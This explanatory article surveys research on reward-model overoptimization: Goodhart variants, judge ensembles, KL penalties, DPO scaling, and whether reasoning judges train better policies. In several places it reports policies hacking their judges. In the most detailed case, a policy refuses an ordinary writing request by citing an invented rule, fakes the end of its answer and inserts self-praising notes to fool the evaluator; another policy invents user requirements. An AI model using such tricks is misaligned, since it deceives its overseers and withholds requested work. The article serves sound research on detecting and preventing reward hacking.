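**Regressional Goodhart** comes from noise. Suppose a proxy score is the gold score plus an independent random error, both following bell curves with mean zero. Selecting the answers with the highest proxy scores then also selects for lucky errors. The expected gold score of an answer with proxy score p is

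p × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error))

If the gold scores have a variance of 4 and the errors a variance of 1, an answer with a proxy score of 5 has an expected gold score of 4. As the proxy score rises, the expected gold score rises by less, but it still rises, so noise of this kind can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues linked this noise to α because it makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score from the start.

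**Extremal Goodhart** happens when optimization produces answers unlike any in the judge's training data, such as much longer ones. Gao and colleagues thought this was the main cause of the falling gold scores and mostly responsible for β. That would explain why β shrinks as proxies grow, if larger models handle unfamiliar answers better.

**Causal Goodhart** happens when a feature correlates with quality without causing it. Informative answers tend to be both good and long, so a judge may learn to reward length. A policy can then add words without adding information. The researchers expected this to look much like regressional Goodhart in their data.

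**Adversarial Goodhart** happens when the policy manipulates the judge. Gao and colleagues believed their models were too weak to do this and warned that their formulas might not hold for stronger ones. Liu and colleagues later trained policies that wrote text aimed at the judge.

This analysis suggests a remedy for extremal Goodhart, which is to keep collecting labels on the policy's latest answers and retraining the judge. Suppose a developer splits a total distance d into k equal stages, with a new judge for each. Each stage gains (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the k stages together gain

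d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra gain is βd log k. In the earlier example, covering the distance to the old peak (d = 7.4) in four stages would raise the gain there from 1.48 to about 3.5. But this assumes that α and β stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up. The formula also can't hold for very large k, because the gain would grow without limit. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula but didn't test it.

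### Several proxy judges instead of one

Retraining a judge requires new labels. Coste and colleagues tried to get more out of the existing labels by training five proxies on the same data. The proxies differed only in the output layer's random starting weights and the order of the training examples. They hoped that if one proxy scored a bad answer too highly, at least one of the others would not.

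They used open models. The gold-standard judge was a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. The proxy judges had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. The researchers combined the five proxy scores in three ways: taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

Suppose the proxies score one answer 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 4.5, and all score another answer 2.3. The first answer has the higher mean, 2.5, because of the single score of 4.5. But its lowest score is 1.9, and subtracting half the variance from its mean leaves about 2.0. The two cautious methods therefore rank the second answer higher, since it scores 2.3 under both.

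In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples and 44M-parameter proxies, all three methods beat the average result of the single proxies. Their final gold scores were up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with a quarter of the labels flipped. With the flipped labels, the policy still overoptimized against the mean but not against the two cautious scores.

The percentages make the improvement sound larger than it was. With the flipped labels, the ensembles' answers had the higher gold score in only about 58% of direct comparisons. With 1.3B proxies, the win rate was 72 to 74% for the mean and the variance penalty, the only two methods with reported results. Ensembles still helped when the researchers used larger proxies or more data, so developers can combine them with either. Four or five proxies did better than three, with little difference between four and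 five.

In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it without a KL penalty. One likely reason is that all five proxies started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same labels, so they probably share some mistakes that combining their scores can't reveal.

Loss on held-out comparisons is a standard accuracy check, but small differences in it between similar proxies seem to be a poor guide to which ones will lead to overoptimization. Among the five 44M proxies, the one with the worst loss didn't lead to overoptimization, while some with better losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that proxies with equal losses are equally robust, but their comparison covered a much wider range of losses.

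### Training without a separate judge

Some methods train a policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons, without a separate judge. The best known is the original, offline form of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO might seem immune to overoptimization because the policy has no proxy judge to exploit.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods, DPO, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven strengths of regularization, which limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. They used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries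 with those in the dataset.

Win rates rose and then fell as KL distance grew. Policies with loose KL limits often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The 1B model overoptimized almost immediately, while the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Smaller models also relied more on answer length.

The overoptimization happens because real datasets of comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of possible answers, so training can shift probability to text that no rater has seen. In one example from Rafailov and colleagues, a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One person preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody rated C. DPO's loss is lowest when A and B have changed in probability by the same factor. A policy that gives each of them 50% achieves this, but so does one that puts nearly all its probability on C.

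The study supports the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues described, but it can't confirm their exact formula. Their reinforcement learning formula had half the error of a quadratic in KL distance. But a quadratic in the square root of KL distance, the form of their best-of-n formula, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning formula.

The design also differs from theirs in that people supplied the preferences in the training data, while GPT-4 scored the results. Some of the decline could therefore come from differences between human and GPT-4 preferences. An experiment with the same labeller and scorer would rule this out.

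### Does a KL penalty help?

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, the usual defence against overoptimization, worked no better than stopping training early. They trained policies with several penalty strengths. At any given KL distance, the gold score was about the same with or without a penalty. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle at a shorter distance.

The penalty did raise the proxy score at each KL distance, so it widened the gap between the proxy and gold scores. A developer watching only the proxy score would have been misled more. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on training settings, and they used no penalty in their other experiments. PPO also limits how much the policy changes in each update, and this seemed to reduce overoptimization more than the explicit penalty did, though they couldn't explain why.

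The results of Coste and colleagues fit this account. With a single proxy and noisy labels, a penalty weight of 0.2 prevented overoptimization but left the policy with a much lower gold score than it could have reached. With either cautious way of combining five proxies, a weight of 0.01 was enough and barely reduced the gold score. The ensemble improved the reward itself, while the large penalty mainly limited how much the policy changed.

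Penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all failed to prevent a collapse in the experiments by Liu and colleagues. They considered this consistent with the 2022 finding. A large enough weight would still prevent a collapse, because it would stop the policy from changing at all. Weights aren't comparable between studies, because their effect depends on the scale of the rewards and on the training algorithm.

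In online DPO, a setting also called β acts as the penalty, with smaller values letting the policy move further. Raychev and colleagues tried five values with a non-reasoning judge, and the smallest gave the best policy. The peak gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1122 at β = 0.002, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01.

The policies had probably not moved far enough to overoptimize, so this result doesn't establish that regularization is harmful. Their KL distances at those peaks were roughly 0.06 and 0.9 nats, although these figures are imprecise because the measurements were smoothed. On a curve that rises and then falls, a policy still on the rising part benefits from moving further. The experiment therefore shows that strong regularization can stop a policy too early, but not how weak the regularization can safely be in a longer run.

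## Do reasoning judges train better policies, and why do two studies disagree?

Penalties and ensembles limit the damage a flawed judge can do. A more direct remedy would be to make the judge more accurate, for example by having it reason before giving its verdict. Two studies from 2026 tested this and reached opposite conclusions. In March, Liu and colleagues reported that reasoning judges produced policies with high gold scores, while non-reasoning judges led to reward hacking every time. In October, Raychev and colleagues reported that non-reasoning judges usually produced the better policies.

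Nobody has run the experiment that would settle the disagreement, but the two studies conflict less than they seem to. The reasoning judges in the October study had learned from verdicts alone, and reasoning judges trained that way also failed in the March study.

### Reasoning judges ahead

Liu and colleagues trained policies against non-reasoning judges. Most of these policies eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores collapsed. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it.

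Policies trained against reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters also earned nearly the maximum score from those judges, but their gold scores rose as well. The rise was slow for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then steep, which suggests that the policies had discovered a new strategy. They had learned to write text that deceived the gold-standard judge, so a "better" policy here means only one with a higher gold score. The smallest reasoning judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, didn't produce this result. The gold scores of its policies peaked higher than those of policies trained against a non-reasoning judge of the same size, then declined less severely.

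Liu and colleagues then varied the judges' training to find out what made the difference. They first trained reasoning judges with reinforcement learning alone, skipping the stage in which a judge imitates gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. These judges still reasoned and agreed well with the gold-standard judge, but the policies hacked them much as they had hacked the non-reasoning judges.

To test whether a non-reasoning judge could do as well as a reasoning judge if given the gold-standard judge's criteria, the researchers had gpt-oss-120b write a rubric for each prompt. They gave the rubrics to a 14B non-reasoning judge, both when training the judge and when training policies against it. The rubrics raised the fine-tuned judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge, but the policies still hacked the judge. One possible reason is that gpt-oss-120b wrote each rubric from the prompt alone,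 so the rubric couldn't identify the flaws in a particular answer.

Finally, they varied how long the judge reasons. They trained 8B judges on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning at low, medium and high effort, and these judges wrote about 43, 200 and 982 tokens per verdict, respectively. Judges that reasoned longer produced better policies, but their agreement was also higher, so this test doesn't show whether length or agreement mattered.

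| Judge | Agreement (alpha) | Result of policy training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B non-reasoning | 0.878 | Reward hacking |
| 14B non-reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Reward hacking |
| 4B reasoning, no imitation | 0.851 | Reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning, no imitation | 0.860 | Reward hacking |
| 8B reasoning, low effort | 0.799 | Worse hacking than at medium effort |
| 8B reasoning, medium effort | 0.860 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
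| 4B reasoning, high effort | 0.859 | High gold scores |
| 8B reasoning, high effort | 0.893 | High gold scores |

Agreement hardly predicts the results in this table. The judge with the highest agreement, 0.897, led to reward hacking. The 4B judge that had imitated gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and the 8B judge that hadn't had almost the same agreement, 0.859 and 0.860, but of the two, only the 4B judge led to policies with high gold scores.

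The ranking also held for pairwise judging, which the researchers tested with 8B judges and a Llama policy. The non-reasoning judge agreed with the gold-standard judge on 90.0% of choices, and the reasoning judge agreed on 94.8%. The policy trained against the non-reasoning judge hacked it, while the policy trained against the reasoning judge earned high scores from the gold-standard judge.

### Non-reasoning judges ahead

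The 32B gold-standard judge that Raychev and colleagues used picks the better of two stories without reasoning first, which kept evaluation manageable. They trained their non-reasoning proxy judges on the gold-standard judge's verdicts with supervised fine-tuning. They trained their reasoning judges with GRPO, which rewarded them for reaching the same verdicts but gave them no reasoning to imitate.

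On pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold-standard judge more often than the non-reasoning judges did at every size. The researchers then trained policies in eight matched settings, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning judge of the same size. In seven of them, the policy trained against the non-reasoning judge reached the higher peak gold rating.

The ratings are on the Elo scale. If two checkpoints have ratings R₁ and R₂, the estimated probability that the gold-standard judge prefers a story from the first is

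1 / (1 + 10^(−(R₁ − R₂)/400))

Elo is the Bradley–Terry model on a stretched scale, where one Bradley–Terry point equals about 174 Elo points. A lead of 100 Elo points gives a 64% probability of winning, and a lead of 400 gives 91%.

| Policy size | Judge size | Non-reasoning judge's lead at the peak | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
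| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead is 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons, and 107 points for the best five checkpoints of each run. Doubling the size of a non-reasoning judge has a slightly larger effect, about 136 points on the researchers' fitted trend. The policies trained against non-reasoning judges were also more stable, losing an average of 60 points between their peak and the end of training, compared with 130 for those trained against reasoning judges.

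The intervals come from a bootstrap, which estimates how much the ratings would have varied with a different sample of comparisons. The researchers drew rows at random, with replacement, from the table of wins and losses used to fit the ratings, so some comparisons appeared more than once and others not at all. They then refitted the ratings, found each run's peak again and recalculated the lead. They did this 200 times, and each interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting leads. Five of the eight intervals lie entirely above zero.

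The bootstrap doesn't account for luck in training, since the researchers ran each setting only once per judge. The eight settings also aren't independent, because four of them share the same two 4B judges. If the 4B reasoning judge happened to turn out badly, it would have affected half the results. The intervals are probably too narrow as well, since the calculation treats comparisons that share a prompt as independent.

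A high gold rating didn't guarantee varied writing, either. With a 4B policy and a 4B non-reasoning judge, 94% of the stories from the best checkpoint began with the same line. A small check with a second judge didn't show clearly which policies wrote better.

#### A more accurate judge that trained worse policies

Raychev and colleagues also saved a 4B reasoning judge every 50 steps as it trained and used each version to train a policy. The judge's agreement with the gold-standard judge rose from 59.7% at the start to 79.2% after 250 steps and 82.3% after 300. But the 250-step version produced a better policy than the 300-step version.

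The two versions had the same size, format and training data, so none of those can explain the result. In its last 50 steps, the judge may have learned ways of judging that work on human stories but fail on a policy's stories. But the result comes from only one comparison, with fewer training prompts than the main experiments, so it may not replicate.

### Possible explanations

In each study, the judges that did better had the same format as the gold-standard judge. Reasoning judges did better when the gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, which reasons, and non-reasoning judges did better when it was the 32B Qwen3 judge, which answers immediately. But sharing a format isn't enough for a judge to succeed, because the judges that Liu and colleagues trained without imitation also reasoned, and they failed.

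The October study's results with untuned judges also count against this explanation. Before fine-tuning, the 4B Qwen3 judge trained a better policy when it reasoned, with a peak of 542 compared with 476 without reasoning, even though the gold-standard judge didn't reason. Fine-tuning reversed the order, raising the peaks to 803 with reasoning and 961 without. The advantage of judging without reasoning therefore came from something that happened in fine-tuning.

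#### Copied reasoning

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their reasoning judges to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning, while Raychev and colleagues rewarded theirs only for correct verdicts. A judge trained on verdicts alone can learn to reach correct verdicts for bad reasons.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which someone says they froze during a presentation. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply over a clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained against this judge could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

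Researchers compared two reasoning judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracy differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. A policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained against RRM-32B collapsed. The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro to check the judges' reasons against reference explanations. On one benchmark, the reasons did not match the references for 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

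Training on verdicts alone seems to make this worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with GRPO, rewarding some for correct verdicts alone and others for correct verdicts supported by the reasons human experts had given. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62% when only verdicts were rewarded, and fell almost to zero when good reasons were rewarded too.

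The researchers then trained policies against each kind of judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, the policy trained against the judge with supervised reasons scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the policy trained against the verdict-only judge.

These results make it plausible that the reasoning judges in the October study did poorly at training policies because of how they had been trained themselves. Raychev and colleagues tested imitation, but it raised a 4B judge's agreement only from 60.0% to 64.7%, compared with 83.2% for GRPO. However, the copied reasoning came from the original Qwen3-32B, which may well disagree with the gold-standard judge about stories. The gold-standard judge produces no reasoning to copy.

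Copied reasoning explains only half of the disagreement. It doesn't explain why non-reasoning judges worked well in October after failing in March.

#### Training method, length and subject

The two studies also trained their policies differently. Liu and colleagues mostly used scores with GRPO, while Raychev and colleagues used comparisons with online DPO. Using comparisons probably didn't cause the disagreement, because Liu and colleagues also tried pairwise judges and got the same ranking.

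DPO's built-in limit on how far the policy moves is a better possible explanation for the disagreement. Liu and colleagues normally used no such limit and trained for longer, so Raychev and colleagues may have stopped before the non-reasoning judges began to fail. But this can't be the whole explanation, because some of their policies trained against reasoning judges had already declined.

The subject might matter too, because reasoning helps a judge check a fact or count words but may help less in deciding whether a story is moving. However, the reasoning judges were more accurate on human-written stories, so the subject can explain the reversal only if reasoning stops helping when a trained policy writes the stories.

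#### Full imitation

In the main results of both studies, the judges that did best had learned to reproduce their gold-standard judge's full output. That output was reasoning and a score in the March study, but only a verdict in the October study. The non-reasoning judges in the March study had learned to reproduce the score without the reasoning. The reasoning judges in the October study had to generate reasoning that their gold-standard judge never used.

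If this is right, one reason full imitation might work is that a judge that closely copies the gold judge may also copy its mistakes. A policy can then exploit those mistakes without lowering its gold score. The deceptive text in the March study fits this explanation, but the only hint of it in the October study is the repeated opening line. The pattern is also a guess made after seeing the results of just two studies, so it needs a proper test.

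### An experiment that could decide

A good test would change one thing at a time. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model that can answer with or without reasoning, such as Qwen3-32B, on the same human preferences to make two gold-standard judges, one that reasons and one that doesn't. Both would label the same answers.

For each gold-standard judge, the researchers would train three proxy judges of equal size. One would give only a verdict, one would learn to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and one would imitate written reasoning before reinforcement learning. The gold-standard judge that doesn't reason produces no reasoning to imitate, so another model would have to write explanations for its verdicts. Lai and colleagues similarly used Gemini 3 Pro to explain existing labels.

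The researchers would then train policies against all six proxies, using both GRPO and online DPO. With three random seeds, this makes 36 runs. The explanations predict different winners:

| Explanation | Best proxy if the gold-standard judge reasons | Best proxy if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Shared format | Either reasoning proxy | Non-reasoning proxy |
| Good reasons make good teachers | Proxy that imitated reasoning | Proxy that imitated reasoning |
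| Full imitation | Proxy that imitated reasoning | Non-reasoning proxy |
| Training method | Depends on GRPO or DPO | Same as in the other column |

Repeating the experiment with stories and with general requests would test whether the subject matters. The researchers should also have both gold-standard judges score every policy. If a policy scores well only with the judge its proxy copied, a likely reason is that the proxy and that judge make the same mistakes.

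### Why static agreement is a poor guide

In both studies, some judges with higher static agreement trained worse policies. A made-up example shows how this can happen. A policy writes good answers 20% of the time and ordinary answers 79% of the time. The other 1% are useless answers that end with the claim "I have checked every step." The gold-standard judge scores these 8, 5 and 2.

Judge A gives the same scores, except that the claim misleads it into giving the useless answers a 9, so it is wrong on 1% of answers. Judge B isn't misled by the claim, but a random 10% of the time it gives an arbitrary score, which averages 4.5.

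Suppose training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(λ × average reward) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. This gives the best policy under a KL penalty with weight 1/λ, so a larger λ means stronger optimization.

| λ | Judge A's score for its policy | Gold score, trained against A | Gold score, trained against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 6.9 | 7.4 |
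| 2 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 8.9 | 2.7 | 8.0 |

Judge B's average scores for the three kinds of answer are 7.65, 4.95 and 2.25. Its errors pull the scores toward the middle but leave them in the right order, so training still favours good answers. Judge A ranks the useless answers first, so they make up half of the policy's output at λ = 3 and 88% at λ = 5. Static agreement doesn't reflect this because it weights each error by how common the answer is before training, and training can make a rare answer common.

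The example makes Judge B look better than it would be in practice. Noisy scores slow training because the policy needs more samples to average them out, and a real judge that is wrong 10% of the time probably makes some of its errors in a pattern that a policy can find.

#### Harmless and helpful errors

The damage from an error also depends on how much it changes the policy. Raychev and colleagues calculate that in DPO, swapping the labels on a pair of stories changes the update by β times the gradient of the log-probability margin between them. Two judges with the same error rate can therefore push a policy in different directions, depending on which pairs they get wrong. The researchers offer this as a possible explanation of their results but didn't measure it.

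In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that some errors hardly matter for a simplified policy with a single prompt. For example, misjudging an answer has a negligible effect if the starting policy almost never writes it. But the probability the theorem allows for such an answer shrinks exponentially with training time. Misjudging an answer that makes up 1% of the output, like the useless ones above, may therefore be harmless in a short run but ruin the policy if training continues for long enough.

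Some of a judge's errors even help training. Suppose a policy often writes a bland poem worth 5, which is above its average, and occasionally an excellent one worth 8. With accurate scores, training may first make the bland poem more common, because it comes up more often, and then stall there for a long time. A judge that wrongly gives the bland poem a 1 steers the policy away from it, though a static test would count that score as a serious mistake.

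Shang and colleagues used the theory to design accuracy measures that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

#### Earlier evidence

Three studies cited in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) had already found that more accurate reward models didn't necessarily train stronger policies.

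In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served in turn as the gold-standard judge, with the other nine as proxies. They calculated the gain from training a policy on each proxy as a fraction of the gain from training one directly on the gold-standard judge.

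Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning, so it accounted for about 41% of the variation under reinforcement learning. Accuracy should have predicted the measure well here, because the models differed mainly in how many random label errors they had trained on. Judges with different formats or training methods probably differ in ways that policies can exploit more easily.

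Wen and colleagues also found that the choice of test answers matters. For reinforcement learning, accuracy was most informative when the test compared very good answers with middling ones, probably because training moves the policy toward better answers. For best-of-n, comparisons between middling and poor answers were more useful. Taking the test answers from the model they later trained didn't consistently help.

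In one group of eight reward models in *RewardBench 2* (2025), the more accurate ones didn't seem to train better policies. The reward models scored between 55.5 and 68.5 on the benchmark, but the policies trained against them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the highest-scoring policy, though the policies' scores are so close that their order may be chance.

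Checking a judge's reasons as well as its verdicts may better predict how well policies trained against it perform. Lai and colleagues found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between verdict accuracy and policy performance. When they counted a verdict as correct only if its reason was also sound, the correlations rose to between 0.92 and 0.96. These figures are probably too optimistic because they come from only a handful of judges, including the one that made a policy collapse. The test also doesn't work for judges that give no reasons.

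Static agreement is still useful for ruling out bad judges. In both studies, fine-tuning the judges greatly improved their agreement with the gold-standard judge and led to policies with higher peak gold scores. Static agreement is much less useful for choosing between judges whose agreement rates are a few points apart.

### How judges age

A judge's accuracy also depends on whether it is grading older or newer models. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Finetuned LLM-Judges*, trained judges on older models' answers to olympiad-style maths problems and tested them on newer models' answers. The older models solved about 25% of the problems and the newer ones about 45%. All nine judges, built from three base models and three training methods, were less accurate on the newer models' answers.

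Retraining on newer answers improved every judge, by up to 7.6 percentage points, and the retrained judges lost little accuracy on older answers. Developers may not need to train a new judge each time, because for two of the three base models, continuing to train the old judge on new answers worked about as well on those answers as training a new one.

In reinforcement learning, the policy also changes after its judge has finished training. The judge's accuracy will probably fall faster than in this study, because the policy moves toward answers the judge overrates. Training a judge to copy good reasoning may not prevent this, since the judges Singh and colleagues tested had learned from another model's written explanations and still lost accuracy.

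Nearly all of the judges also did worse on new questions than on new answers to questions from their training data. A developer who tests a judge on familiar questions will therefore overestimate how well it will do in policy training, where the questions are usually new. A more realistic test would use new questions and the policy's latest answers, and the developer would have to repeat it as the policy changes.

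## Can a policy fool the gold-standard judge too?

When an experiment defines an answer's quality as the score the gold-standard judge gives it, no policy can fool that judge, because its scores are correct by definition. Yet Liu and colleagues call the answers with the highest gold scores in their study deceptive, which relies on a standard from outside the experiment.

We can check the gold-standard judge's verdicts against its own instructions. Under those instructions, it should penalize answers crafted to win high scores, so giving a manipulative answer a 9 is an error, whatever anyone thinks good writing is. An answer key allows a stricter check. A judge that approves 2 + 2 = 5 is wrong, even if an experiment treats its verdicts as the truth.

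### What the highest-scoring policy wrote

Liu and colleagues discovered the problem by reading the answers. Their main example is a Llama-3.1-8B policy after 1,100 steps of training against a 4B reasoning judge. One prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing a nonexistent platform rule against this kind of writing. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the answer was over, followed by text that looked like someone else's notes on the answer. In those notes, it praised the refusal and quoted the invented rule, which banned almost exactly what the user had requested.

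Gpt-oss-120b gave this answer a 9. In its written reasoning, it treated the invented rule as real, concluded that refusing was correct and found no adversarial content. This is a factual error about who wrote which part of the text. The researchers read about 100 of the policy's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

They then tried to fix the judge's prompt, which already marked where each answer began and ended. They changed its format, content and structure, described this trick, and added rules to the system message, which a model should obey over any other text. The judge still failed to detect the trick, even though OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to resist instructions hidden in the text it reads.

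This is the adversarial Goodhart effect. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to produce it. The proxy judge may have acquired gpt-oss-120b's vulnerability along with its reasoning.

### The same policy under GPT-4.1

If copying were the whole explanation, the trick should fail on a judge that the proxy had never imitated. Liu and colleagues tested this on Arena-Hard-V2, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The benchmark has 250 creative-writing prompts and 500 hard prompts, which include software engineering and maths questions. These are the percentages of comparisons won against the benchmark's baseline, after an adjustment for style:

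| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4 | 86.8 |
| Llama policy, pairwise 8B reasoning judge | 90.8 | 86.2 |
| Llama policy, pointwise 4B reasoning judge | 89.6 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2 | 48.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2 | 55.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.5 | 47.9 |

The policy that refuses ordinary requests scored 89.6% on creative writing, above much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. It scored far lower on hard prompts, and policies that started from the two Qwen models didn't reach the same level on the benchmark.

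The policy trained against a pairwise judge used a more effective version of the manipulation. It too faked the end of the text and praised itself, but it also added invented requirements to the user's request. Its own answer met these requirements, while the rival answer usually wouldn't, since it was written without knowledge of them. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the requirements as the user's own. Without the style adjustment, this policy won 99.2% of creative-writing comparisons and 97.2% of those on hard prompts. Scoring the same answers with the added text removed would show how much of that success came from the manipulation.

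### Maths problems with an answer key

Reading a hundred essays can reveal a trick, but it is hard to tell from them what share of a judge's approvals are deserved. With maths problems, researchers can measure that share by training a policy on the judge's verdicts alone and using an answer key only to check the results.

Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, did this with grade-school word problems. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and the eight judges were chat models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, used without further training. Each judge received the problem and the policy's solution, but not the correct answer. The reward was the judge's confidence that the final answer was right. Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge. Six appear below, with values from the start of training and step 150.

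| Policy | Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo-2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it. Average accuracy did not rise by as much as 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings, even at its best checkpoint.

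To check whether the policies could have learned more in so few steps, Wang trained both on the correct answers with the same settings. The 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points on 500 test problems, so the judges' rewards caused its lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the 7B judge may not have caused its flat accuracy. The judges' rewards do appear to explain its falls to 9% and 2%, because nothing like them happened when it trained on the correct answers.

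Accuracy on the training samples was misleading. It rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, including from 23% to 47% for the 0.5B policy with the 7B judge. Wang examined four of the rising pairings and found that the policy's random samples had mostly moved closer to its single most probable answer, which was correct no more often than before. Training on correct answers had the same effect early on.

The wrong answers that judges accepted contained no fake notes or invented rules. In one problem, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter draws 3 more than Randy, and Quincy draws 20 more than Peter. The policy correctly worked out that Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it. An AI agent sorted 220 accepted answers by their first error. Of these, 127 had a wrong plan, such as a missing step, and 54 had an arithmetic slip. A filter for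 manipulative text would miss all of these answers.

#### Stronger judges accepted fewer wrong answers

A judge's false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts. Judges start with different rates, so Wang measured how much of the remaining room for error training used up:

depth = (final rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate)

If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers before training and 60% afterwards, the depth is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5.

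With the 0.5B policy, the depth was 0.98 for the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge, 0.82 for the 3B and 0.37 for the 7B. The larger Llama and OLMo-2 judges also did better than the smaller ones, but depth didn't depend only on size. Among the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it ranged from 0.37 for Qwen2.5 to 0.85 for OLMo-2.

A judge's initial skill at telling the policy's correct answers from its wrong ones also predicted depth (correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), though the true relationship could be weak. The result fits the earlier evidence that static tests can identify bad judges, since these judges ranged from poor to fairly good. Even the best judge, the 7B Qwen2.5, ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers.

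### Errors that other judges accept too

Wrong answers that fool one judge often fool others. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3-4B model write several answers to each grade-school maths problem and judge them without seeing the solution. Zhou trained the model on these verdicts with DPO and checked the final answers against a "hidden anchor", an answer key that neither the policy nor the judge saw.

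After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had stayed at about 20%. In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed.

Accuracy was low because Zhou had deliberately switched off the model's reasoning and asked for short, structured answers. The size of the gap depends heavily on this choice. A judge can't approve more than 100% of answers, so

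pass rate − accuracy ≤ 1 − accuracy

At 20% accuracy, the gap can reach 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured 74. When the model could reason, its accuracy before training was 84%, so the gap could be at most 16 points, and Zhou measured about 9. A judge's errors therefore do the most damage on tasks that the policy mostly gets wrong, where a developer most needs a reliable judge.

Zhou then tested the policy's answers on judges not used in training. The false-positive rate rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge, from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge and from 57% to 77% for a larger Qwen3 judge. Even a panel drawn from three model families, which accepted an answer only by unanimous vote, accepted 55% of the wrong answers. This makes the GPT-4.1 result less surprising, because judges from different developers seem to accept many of the same wrong answers.

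The effect doesn't appear in every run, so a researcher who trains a single policy could easily miss it. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma policy, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs, with no real change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two.

#### Making the judge answer first

The Qwen3-4B judge could solve 93% of these problems by itself, so it was capable of spotting wrong answers. Zhou first told it to recompute the answer and reject the solution if unsure, but it still accepted 72% of wrong answers. Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's solution throughout. Zhou's explanation is that a proposed answer biases the judge's working toward that answer unless the judge has already committed to one.

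This also worked during training. When the judge worked out its own answer without seeing the policy's, and the reward came from comparing the two, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

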